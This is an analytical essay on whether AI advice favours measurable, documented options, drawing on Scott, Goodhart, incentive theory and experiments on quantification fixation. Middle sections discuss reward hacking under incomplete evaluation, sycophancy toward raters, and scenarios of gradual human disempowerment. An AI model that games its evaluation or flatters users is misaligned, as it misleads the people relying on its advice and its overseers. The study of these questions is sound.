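# Whether AI advice favours measurable, documentable and standardized options

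## What the claim says, and why a shared direction would matter

People now ask language models for advice on budgets, hiring, medical care and public policy. Some critics allege that this advice leans toward options that can be measured, documented and standardized, much as the political scientist James C. Scott said modern states do. On this view, the models have a legibility lean, meaning that they favour such options more than the evidence warrants. A stronger version of the claim holds that many small and apparently unrelated habits of these models come from this one lean. Little evidence bears directly on either version, and some of it suggests the opposite.

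Suppose the manager of a rural clinic asks a model how to cut missed appointments, and she can afford only one of two options. One is a text-message reminder service, whose vendor reports that missed appointments fell from 18 to 12 per cent at similar clinics. The other is keeping a part-time receptionist who, the manager says, knows which patients need a lift and which will come only if someone rings their daughter. The model recommends the reminders. That is reasonable so far, because the reported fall is evidence, and a manager's warm description of a colleague is usually weaker evidence. The recommendation would show a lean only if the model gave the figures more weight than they deserve. For example, it might stick to the reminders after learning that half the patients have no mobile signal, or switch to the receptionist once someone attached a percentage to her that was no better supported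 than the manager's description.

### What makes an option legible

An option is legible if someone can measure, document or standardize its merits, so that a distant party can check and compare it. The reminder service has all three properties. The clinic can count missed appointments, the vendor can put the settings in a manual, and a health authority can run the same system at forty sites. The three properties are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because they so often occur together.

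Measurement, documentation and standardization can occur separately, and some of the best examples come from Scott. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) reports that in the part of Malaysia Scott knew best, someone who asked how far it was to the next village would probably hear "three rice-cookings". This is a good measurement for a person on foot, but it isn't standardized, because it depends on the local rice. The *pinte* of eighteenth-century France wasn't standardized either, since it held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia entry on the elm, which Scott quotes, documents uses such as water wheels, coffins, winter feed for cattle and a remedy for broken bones, with hardly any measurements. A standard can also exist without measuring anything. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's essay in the web magazine Cato Unbound, describes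 a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. State maps label it Route 77, which only identifies the road, but an ambulance dispatcher needs nothing more.

An experiment that describes one option with a number and the other in words tests the effect of measurement, but not of documentation or standardization. That limit applies to quantification fixation, the finding that people shift toward the option that is better on whichever attribute they see as a number.

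The more legible answer is also not always the more informative one. In Scott's example, a farmer says that a plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice. A ten-year average of 5.6 baskets is more exact and easier to enter in a table, but the farmer's range is more useful for judging how much the yield varies. When the figure is the best guide, favouring the legible option does no harm.

### The forest, and the knowledge it left out

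Scott's central case is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted to know how much revenue its forests could yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann surveyed a sample plot by sending assistants through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and the number of nails used gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could use their tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The tables left out everything the crown did not sell, such as fodder, thatch, fruit and medicinal bark.

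The foresters then replanted the forest to match their description of it. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted trees of one age, mostly Norway spruce, in straight rows. A crew with little experience could now work from written rules. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, and foresters in France, the United States and British India learned the method. Peasants lost their grazing, food and firewood. Then the second crop grew badly. Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

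The delay makes advice like this hard to judge. The policy eventually reduced timber yields, the very quantity the foresters tracked, but for most of a century their figures made it look excellent.

Scott uses the Greek term *metis* for what such schemes ignore, which is practical, local knowledge that is hard to write down as rules. He observes that one could write out instructions for riding a bicycle, but it is hard to imagine a novice riding off on the first try with their help. The clinic receptionist's knowledge is of this kind, so she has no figures to offer, and a model given only the manager's message has little of her knowledge to work with.

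The analogy between states and language models has limits, and Scott identifies some of them. He says he makes no blanket case against planning. The disasters in his book required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it, as well as a taste for tidy order. His officials also had a motive for simplifying, since they wanted taxes, soldiers and control. A chatbot has no such motive, so the forest example suggests a pattern to look for but not a mechanism. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, notes that a language model is neither a set of rules nor metis, and leaves open whether such models will worsen or ease the problems Scott described. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University comes somewhat closer to a mechanism. It treats language models as compressed summaries, comparable to official statistics,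 and points out that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. That is a reason to expect a model to handle the unusual clinic badly, but not, by itself, to expect it to prefer the option with the percentage.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which is often confused with Scott's idea, concerns proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. It holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that, in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar short form in 1997, writing about audits of British universities.

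Scott's 2010 essay gives a good example, though he does not use the name. In the 1790s France began to tax houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them by walking around the building and bigger houses had more of them. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could raise the rate to recover its losses, but by Scott's account the harm to rural health lasted more than a century.

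Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure once people aim at it, whereas a legibility lean affects which option an adviser picks. Either can occur without the other, but they occur together when someone takes the legible option and then starts aiming at its measure. The clinic that buys reminders will watch its missed-appointment rate, and its staff can improve that rate by declining to book patients who tend not to turn up. Formal models of proxies specify when a measure should diverge from its goal in this way.

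### How the worry reached AI safety

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought measurability into debates about catastrophic risk. He says that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods and badly for others. It works better for persuading someone than for helping them work out what is true, and better for reducing reported crime than for preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap, he argues, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever scores well. He writes that this search will "amplify existing institutional and social dynamics that already favor easily-measured goals". In his scenario, society keeps correcting its proxy measures until the corrections become too complicated for people to make. In one of his examples, investors who want to do good with their profits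 end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have.

Christiano's claim is about strong optimization toward measurable goals. It does not imply that a model asked to choose between two options at a clinic would favour the one with figures. If models do favour such options, that would be one more way for the process he describes to happen. He offered a scenario without data, and it drew doubts early. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about and lists three objections, without claiming that any is decisive.

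Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did. In the paper's account of the state, politicians keep their formal powers but rely on AI advice about what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law already is. The authors also expect many small shifts to erode human influence, even without a single dramatic advance.

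They come close to the legibility claim when they suggest that culture may come to favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on, and that laws may come to suit machines better than human readers. In both cases, though, the distant party that reads and compares is a machine, so a rule could be legible to the system but opaque to the citizen. Their main argument rests on incentives and the replacement of labour, and it would hold even if models did not favour legible options. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this type for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

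The idea in the legibility claim that small shifts can add up comes from Kulveit and colleagues. Whether they do add up depends on what it means for them to share a direction.

### Four things that "common direction" can mean

A quirk is a small, repeatable tendency in a model's choices or advice. Each quirk pushes toward one pole of some choice, for example centralize or decentralize. Someone who says that a model's quirks share a direction may mean any of the following:

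1. The quirks push outcomes the same way. The model's advice tilts toward central purchasing, toward written policy over a manager's discretion and toward pay by results, and in each case the favoured pole is the legible one.
2. The quirks vary together across models. Models with a strong tilt toward written policy also have a strong tilt toward pay by results, and models with a weak tilt on one have a weak tilt on the other. A statistician could then infer a latent factor, an unobserved variable that accounts for the pattern.
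3. The quirks have one cause in training. The cause might be a reward model (a model that developers train to score answers, and whose scores they use to train another model) that gives higher scores to answers with figures in them.
4. One internal direction carries the quirks. That is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that tracks the trait. Researchers can strengthen or remove it and see whether the quirks change with it.

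These claims are largely independent. If every model had the same sixteen quirks at the same strength, all toward the legible pole, no latent factor would show up because nothing would vary across models. Conversely, if the models that lean most toward written policy also lean most toward local control of budgets, those two quirks would vary together while favouring opposite poles. A single cause in training can also have effects in different directions. For example, a reward for confident answers might favour a percentage in one conversation and a bold hunch in another.

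Quirks need only push outcomes the same way to accumulate. Sixteen quirks with unrelated causes add up just as fully as sixteen with one cause. The other senses of a shared direction matter for what developers and auditors could do about the quirks. A developer could repair a single training cause in one place, and auditors could monitor a single internal direction. If quirks vary together, an auditor who measures a few can predict the rest. Since quirks can add up without varying together, a study that looks for a latent factor and finds none provides little evidence about whether they add up.

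The claim of a shared direction has a weakness, because someone must decide which option in each choice counts as more legible. A decentralized purchasing system with published league tables, for example, may be easier to check from a distance than a central office that does not publish its reasoning, even though central purchasing looks like the more legible option. A researcher who classifies the options after seeing the results can make any set of quirks appear to share a direction.

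### Sixteen small quirks

If sixteen quirks each move a choice by 1 percentage point and their effects add, the net shift depends on their directions. Each effect is +1 if it favours the legible pole and −1 if it favours the other. If the signs are independent and equally likely, each effect has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add to 16, so the net shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √16 = 4 points. If every sign is positive, the net shift is 16 points.

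A 16-point shift would turn an even split into 66 to 34, changing about 160 of every thousand such decisions. If the quirks had random signs, the typical shift would be about 40 decisions, in a direction nobody could predict. The gap widens as the number of quirks, *n*, increases, because the total grows with *n* when the signs match and with the square root of *n* when they are random. A hundred one-point quirks would add up to 100 points with matching signs and typically about 10 with random signs. Simple addition no longer works at that stage, since an even split can shift by at most 50 points.

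A modest majority of quirks favouring the legible pole is enough to produce a net shift that matters. If each quirk independently has a three-in-four chance of favouring that pole, the expected net shift is 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

Even if the direction of a model's tilt is random, the tilt can still be a problem when many people consult the same model. The quirks of a thousand human advisers would largely cancel out, whereas a single model gives every office that asks the same 4-point tilt in the same direction.

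The sum also depends on the quirks being distinct. A preference for figures and a preference for documented evidence may be one habit, since documents tend to contain figures. If the sixteen quirks are really four habits, each measured in four ways, the same-sign total is 4 points rather than 16.

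## Theoretical reasons to expect a lean, and reasons against it

Good advice favours the measured option to some degree, because a precise measurement deserves more trust than a vague one. A legibility lean is any preference beyond the justified amount, so the theory has to start with how much is justified.

### When the measured option is the right choice

Suppose an adviser compares two programmes. Similar programmes in the past had an average value of 50, with a standard deviation of 20. A careful evaluation of option A gives a reading of 60, and evaluations of this kind have errors with a standard deviation of 5. For option B there is only the impression of someone who worked on it. That impression comes to 70 on the same scale, and such impressions have errors of 30. If values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate starts at 50 and moves toward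 the reading by the fraction

k = (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance).

For A, k = 400/(400 + 25) = 0.94, and the estimate is 50 + 0.94 × 10 = 59.4. For B, k = 400/(400 + 900) = 0.31, and the estimate is 50 + 0.31 × 20 = 56.2. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. An unbiased adviser picks A, even though B has the higher reading. B is really the better programme about two times in five, but no other rule does better on average.

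The two estimates are equal when B reads 80.6, so an adviser is right to choose A when B reads 75 but biased if it still chooses A when B reads 95. The reading at which an adviser switches to B also shows how strong its lean is. An adviser that treats the error in B's reading as 45 instead of 30 won't switch until B reads 107.

Shrinkage can also favour the vaguer option. If A's reading is 40 and B's is 30, the estimates after shrinkage are 40.6 and 43.8. The unbiased adviser picks B, because a poor reading from an unreliable source is weak evidence that a programme is bad. An adviser that picks the measured option in both this case and the original one has a lean.

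The benchmark assumes that both options have the same prior and that the client cares only about average value, but a real choice may not meet these assumptions. A client who can't risk a bad outcome may sensibly accept a lower average value for more certainty, and one who will face the same choice every year may sensibly try B once to learn its value. A study that reports a lean has to rule out these explanations, or at least state the client's aims clearly enough to exclude them.

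### A worker with one measured task

Economists worked out long ago how measurement can pull effort away from whatever lies outside it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer and a worker who divides his effort among several tasks. The worker chooses efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ) at a private cost C(t), and the employer receives the benefit B(t). The employer cannot observe effort directly. She sees only signals, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is a normally distributed error with covariance matrix Σ. She pays a wage that is linear in the signals, w = αᵀx + β. The worker dislikes risk to a degree r, and the employer is indifferent to it. The best contract then maximizes

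B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

on the condition that the worker picks whichever t maximizes αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The last term of the employer's formula is the cost of letting the worker's income depend on luck.

Their running example is a teacher who can work on basic skills, which tests measure with error variance σ², and on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best rate of pay for test results is

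α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate of pay for test results is 0.5. If C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to 0.29. If the teacher can move attention freely between the tasks, it is zero, because any payment for test results draws effort away from thinking skills.

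Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract for a home contractor in their example pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk. Finishing on time is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are impossible to measure. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor entirely neglects the unmeasured part, and that he will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. A bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, making the job worthless to the homeowner.

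Holmstrom and Milgrom's model concerns workers who respond to pay, and it does not cover how an adviser compares two options. It does identify situations in which the measurable option is a mistake. For example, a language model would be wrong to advise a head teacher to pay staff by test scores if the tests miss much of what matters and teachers can easily shift their attention to what is tested. That would be an error whatever anyone's preference for numbers. The paper also gives reason to think that employers often avoid this error. It cites research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own sales staff instead of independent agents. In the model, using in-house staff goes with weaker sales incentives.

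### A proxy that leaves something out

An employer can weaken a bonus once she sees the damage it does, but the machine modelled in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) keeps optimizing a fixed proxy. In the model, the world has L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and human utility U(s) is continuous and increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. The machine's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the machine increases it step by step as far as the constraint allows.

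Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process could not have settled. This need not be harmful, since the floor may be an acceptable level.

The other main theorem describes when optimizing an incomplete proxy is harmful. It concerns worlds in which pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact for every u. In those worlds, and only in those, optimizing any incomplete proxy brings utility down to any given level u or lower if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue,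 quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, total utility rises for a while, then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

A model that answers a clinic manager's question once is not optimizing in this sense. The theorems become relevant if the clinic adopts the reminder service and then bases decisions on its missed-appointment rate for years. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the damage can be avoided if the machine keeps the omitted attributes constant or, under further conditions, if a person can revise the proxy at intervals. A manager who comes back every few months with whatever the figures leave out is doing something like revising the proxy.

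### Why a mild lean is hard to notice

A small budget illustrates the omission theorem. Suppose someone divides 10 units of money between x, which has a measure, and y, which has none. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, with a value of 4.47. Someone who follows a proxy that ignores y spends everything on x. This leaves y at its minimum of zero, as the theorem requires, and gives a value of √10 = 3.16. The loss can get no larger because y cannot fall below zero, and the unlimited losses require a much lower minimum.

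If an adviser counts y at only a fraction w of its worth, it maximizes √x + w√y, which gives y = w²x.

| Weight on y | Spent on x and y | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 4.47 | none |
| 0.9 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.47 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 4.44 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 4.24 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 9.6 and 0.4 | 3.72 | 16.8% |
| 0 | 10.0 and 0.0 | 3.16 | 29.3% |

At a weight of 0.8, spending on y falls by 22 per cent, but total value falls by only 0.6 per cent. Someone who looks at overall results would never see the difference, although the people who depend on y might. For a mild lean, the loss grows roughly with the square of the lean, so small shifts away from the best split reduce total value very little. A mild lean could therefore persist for a long time without anyone noticing, but it would do little harm in a single decision.

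That reassurance depends on the adviser accounting for diminishing returns. If it maximizes x + 0.8y instead, it spends all 10 units on x, because each unit spent there always adds more to the total than a unit spent on y. The loss is then as large as if y had a weight of zero.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for proxies that count everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They are responding partly to Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. They call a state efficient if raising one attribute would mean lowering another. When the set of possible states is bounded, some such proxy is certain to bring value down to a level η or lower if and only if at least one efficient state has a value that low. In the budget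 example, the worst efficient state spends everything on x, so 3.16 is the lowest value that such a proxy can lead to. They prove only that harmful proxies exist, and point out that this leaves open how often training would produce one.

A slight error in the reward can also have large effects when choices are made in sequence. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate goal before reaching a final one. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there. Going on would earn a large reward, but it would also commit the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state, which lowers the average. A clinic could get stuck in a similar way if it valued a low missed-appointment rate slightly for its own sake and kept improving the rate without ever turning to its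 patients' health.

### Four routes into a language model

None of these results shows that a language model leans this way. If one does, the most likely causes are its training text, the rewards used in training, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a habit of preferring advice that someone can defend.

Models are trained on what people wrote down, and people may have written more about successes that came with figures. For this to cause a lean, the written record would have to cover the successes of legible options better than those of other options. The model would have to treat an option with few written successes as poor rather than unfamiliar. The error would also have to persist when the user describes the option in detail. In the benchmark, this error would be a wrong prior. If the adviser starts unmeasured options at 40 instead of 50, it keeps picking A until B reads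 103.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives some support, but only to the claim about the written record, and its examples come from institutions, not training data. One example is that hospitals track length of stay and readmissions but may miss the emotional and family side of care. However, language models learn from much more than official records, including memoirs, novels, complaints about targets and criticism of the kind Scott wrote, any of which could push a model the other way. Researchers could test whether the written record causes a lean by training small models on different mixtures of text and comparing their advice.

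Rewards could favour whatever a grader can check. Developers often train a model against the scores of a reward model, or against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to this situation. An answer has N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K < N. If wᵢ is the true importance of quality i and rᵢ is the weight it gets in the evaluation, the trained model behaves as if its importance were

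λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not.

Here λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's true aims, drives behaviour. If λ = 0.2 and all the weights are 1, covered qualities keep a weight of 1 and the others fall to 0.8, as in the budget table. Wang and Huang prove that, for any λ between 0 and 1, the model puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation does not cover.

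This is the most developed of the four routes, but it has gaps. One is that the theory concerns the qualities of an answer, while the legibility claim concerns the option the answer recommends. Connecting them would require showing that answers recommending the legible option score better because those recommendations are easier to support. That is plausible, since a rubric item such as "cites specific evidence" is easier to satisfy when recommending the reminder service than when recommending the receptionist. But a rubric could equally well include "takes account of patients without a mobile signal", which would probably favour the receptionist.

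Another gap in the argument is the assumption that a quality the evaluation does not explicitly cover gets no weight. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score is the worst case, because it compresses every quality into one number. But a single score that gave each quality its true weight would be a perfect reward. Any distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, and a reader who grades an answer as a whole may well respond to good judgement that no checklist mentions.

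The direction is uncertain too. Even a quality that the evaluation covers can get too little effort if the evaluation favours another strongly enough. Wang and Huang's example is sycophancy, in which human raters reward answers that please the user. A sycophantic model might tell a manager who obviously likes her receptionist to keep her, which is an error away from the legible option. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, so theirs is a prediction, but researchers can test it before a model's release by checking how much a reward model's score changes when an answer swaps a description for an equally informative figure.

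Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which might favour options whose merits are easy to state. This would happen only if the final choice depended on the written steps, which is not guaranteed, and if the legible option's merits were easier to put into words. A percentage is easy to state, but so is "she knows which patients need a lift". Written reasoning therefore seems to favour merits that someone can describe over those nobody can describe, and much of what a client tells an adviser is already in words. It could even reduce a lean, because the model can use it to consider whether the vendor's figures apply to a clinic with poor mobile coverage. Researchers could test the effect by giving a model the same choices with and without written reasoning and comparing its switching points.

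Human advisers have another reason to prefer the documented option, since they can defend it if things go wrong. A chatbot does not lose its job over bad advice, so it could pick up this habit only indirectly, perhaps from cautious professional writing in its training text or from raters who rewarded answers that sound safe. The closest source is an essay in *Metis AI* by Li (2026), who argues that some tasks, such as signing a routine tax return, require a particular person to take legal or professional responsibility, however easy the task is. That explains why the clinic manager might want a defensible answer, but it is not evidence that a model prefers to give one.

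If a manager has to justify her decision to a health authority, advice that favours the documented option may be what she needs. Favouring that option is a lean only if the model assumes she has such an audience when she doesn't. An experimenter could test this by telling the model in some conversations that a board will review the decision, and in others that nobody will. The same defensive answer in both cases would support the idea that the model assumes a reviewer by default.

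### The argument that language models need metrics less

One reason not to expect a lean is that language models can work with detailed accounts that institutions once had to reduce to metrics. Scott's states counted and standardized because they could not read and compare thousands of differing accounts. Kommers and colleagues use the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term "thick description" for an account that includes the context that gives an action its meaning. Their example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand islanders crossed dangerous seas to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the transactions alone would not show that the objects were marks of achievement and standing. Until recently, only trained people could write and interpret such accounts, so they were impractical on a large scale. Language models can do part of this work. If institutions relied on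 metrics because they could not read enough accounts, a system that reads them quickly has less need of metrics.

The benchmark shows how strong this argument could be. One impression of option B has an error of 30. If a model reads 36 independent accounts and averages them, the error falls to 30/√36 = 5, the same as for the careful evaluation of A. If the average is still 70, the best estimate for B becomes 68.8, compared with 59.4 for A. Real accounts are rarely independent, because people who work together tend to share enthusiasms. But even if all 36 share an error with a standard deviation of 15, which reading more accounts would not remove, the estimate for B is 62.3, still higher than A's. A committee with only an afternoon might read three of those accounts and rely on the figure for A instead.

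Unlike an official form, a chat can also include a follow-up question about what the receptionist actually does all day. A model has presumably seen the standard objections to basing pay on test scores many times in its training text. On this view there is little reason to expect a lean toward measurable, documentable and standardized options, and a model might even lean the other way by giving a vivid story more weight than it deserves.

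Kommers and colleagues argue for a position without testing it in an experiment, and they say their concern is what institutions can process, not how AI models represent meaning internally. A model can read 36 accounts accurately and still recommend the option with the percentage. Their most concrete proposal would also produce numbers. Social scientists often turn texts into data by writing a detailed definition of what they are looking for and scoring each text, perhaps from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that language models could both write and apply these scoring schemes, with human coders checking a sample. The receptionist's merits would then have a score, and keeping her would become a legible option too. They list several ways this could go wrong, including that it might leave standardization in place and only make it harder to see.

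### What may be lost in writing things down

Li argues that reducing the effort of reading cannot solve the whole problem, because some knowledge is lost when it is written down. Li calls the recoverable part operational metis. This is familiarity with a particular system, such as an engineer's sense of which database fails under which load, and automation can gradually absorb it. Constitutive metis is knowledge that formalization destroys. Li's main example is an oncologist planning treatment with an elderly patient and a divided family. What the patient understands, and whether his daughter is speaking for him or out of her own grief, become clear only in the conversation, which also changes them. Li contrasts this with piloting a ship, because a patient changes in response to the doctor, while a harbour's channels stay the same however well the pilot knows them.

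The receptionist could write down some of what she knows, such as which patients need a lift, and a model could use the list. But part of her value may be that patients pick up the phone because she is the one calling, which a list can't supply.

Li supports the distinction with social theory and case descriptions, and offers no experiment to test it. The main difficulty is that the distinction may be impossible to refute. If a model learns to handle a delicate task from written notes, a defender can say that the knowledge was operational all along. Doctors also take over each other's patients using notes, which loses some knowledge but clearly not all of it. Li also expects the limits to persist with larger models and better data, which is a strong prediction to base on definitions.

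Even if Li is right about the loss, advice need not lean, because an adviser can correct for it. In the original example, suppose that written impressions of programmes like B understate their value by 11 points on average. The adviser should then treat B's 70 as 81, which is just above the switching point, and choose B. An adviser that takes the 70 at face value and chooses A has a lean, even though its arithmetic is correct. Li's argument therefore supports the legibility claim only if written accounts systematically understate unmeasured options and models fail to correct for this.

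The benchmark does not apply to some of Li's cases. In one, a relief organization divides medical supplies among three refugee camps during an outbreak. An algorithm assigns 60 per cent to the camp with the highest infection rate and only 10 per cent to a camp that shelters a persecuted minority. Li argues that more data would not settle the matter, because the people involved disagree about what counts as need. The shrinkage calculation requires a true value for the readings to estimate, and here the parties dispute what that value is. A researcher would have to take a side in that dispute before calling the recommendation a legibility lean.

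## Experiments on people choosing between numbers and words

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people lean toward figures by keeping the facts the same and changing only their format. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and preregistered all of them, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute and worse on another. The researchers randomly chose which attribute appeared as a number and which as words, icons or a bar graph. They report that 20 experiments showed quantification fixation, a shift toward the option that was better on the numbered attribute. The other experiment tested a rival explanation.

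### The same facts in two formats

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Milton, at $100 a night with a rating of 3, and Hotel Luxe, at $400 with a rating of 5. One group saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars. Everyone knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out what each symbol was worth. Luxe was chosen by 51.6 per cent of the people who saw numerical ratings and 33.0 per cent of those who saw numerical prices.

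The effect does not seem to arise only because a row of symbols is vaguer than a price. In another experiment, people chose a summer intern from two candidates whose grades appeared either as letters or as the matching ranges, such as A or 93–97 per cent. The candidate who was stronger in management won 84 per cent of the choices when the management grades were numbers and 69 per cent when they were letters. The effect was about as large in a choice between conference sites, where participants could see a key that matched each verbal score to its number ("excellent" meant 5, "moderate" meant 3).

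| Option | People in the two groups | Chosen when its stronger attribute was the number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was the number | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated, dearer hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Better-connected conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee more likely to advance | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
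| Worker with the better maths score | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity with the better accountability score, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| The same charity, representative US sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The promotion experiment added two groups that saw both attributes in the same format, to show how people choose when formats aren't mixed. This brought the total to 2,000 participants. They chose between a software engineer with a 95 per cent chance of advancing and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the firm, and another with chances of 80 and 90 per cent. When both attributes were numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were verbal ("almost certain", "likely"), 32.7 per cent did, which is not a statistically significant difference. Giving a number only for advancement raised the share to 44.2 per cent, and giving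 one only for retention lowered it to 21.8 per cent. The distortion therefore came from mixing the formats.

The effect also held when choices had consequences. In one experiment, participants hired a real online worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They knew the candidates' scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, and participants earned 6 per cent less when the angles score was shown as a number than when the maths score was. Showing information as a number can therefore improve a decision if that information is the better predictor.

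In the charity experiment, 701 people recruited in university laboratories and a Chicago storefront each directed a real dollar to one of two environmental charities. Which charity the majority chose depended on the format. Chang and colleagues also ran the choice on Facebook and Instagram, with a $1,000 donation at stake. They recruited only 236 of the 1,000 people they wanted, and the 12.7-point gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The gap was close in size to those in the other experiments, so it is weak evidence in the same direction.

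### Why numbers get more weight

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to how easily people can compare numbers. Their most direct test asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare. With the easy numbers, people chose the more beneficial park 84.1 per cent of the time when benefit was numerical and 75.0 per cent when efficiency was. With the awkward numbers, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent. Chang and colleagues describe this as a weaker effect, but the 5.7-point gap runs the other way, toward the option that looked better on the graph, and is about twice its standard error, so the presence of digits is evidently not what attracts people.

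In the representative sample, participants rated their comfort with numbers on a six-point scale, and each extra point of comfort went with a gap about 10 points wider. Their scores on a short test of numerical ability made no detectable difference to the gap.

The paper's supplementary materials address several rival explanations. Participants did not think an attribute mattered more because it had a number. Most of them (77.6 per cent) correctly saw that the differences were the same size in both formats, and drawing their attention to this did not shrink the effect. One result fits the paper's explanation less well. When people saw a single hotel, with no second one to compare it with, 72.4 per cent booked Luxe if its rating was given as a number and 40.2 per cent if its price was. They knew the range of prices and ratings on the site, however, so they may have compared Luxe with that.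 Chang and colleagues think the effect probably has several causes, and they leave open whether people also trust numbers more.

### When the effect would add up

Quantification fixation favours whichever attribute is given as a number. People shift toward comfort when the rating is a number, and similar people shift toward saving money when the price is.

Whether it pushes a whole society one way depends on which goods usually have numbers. Suppose a number shifts choices by *d* points toward the option it favours. In a fraction *p* of decisions the number is on cost, and in the rest it is on a competing good such as comfort. The net shift toward the cheaper option is

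*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

Half the gap in the hotel experiment gives *d* = 9.3 points. If the number describes the cost as often as it describes the competing good, the shifts cancel. If it describes the cost nine times in ten, the net shift is 7.4 points. This assumes the effect is equally strong in both directions, which was not quite true in the promotion experiment, where the share rose 13.9 points from the average of the two baselines and fell 8.5.

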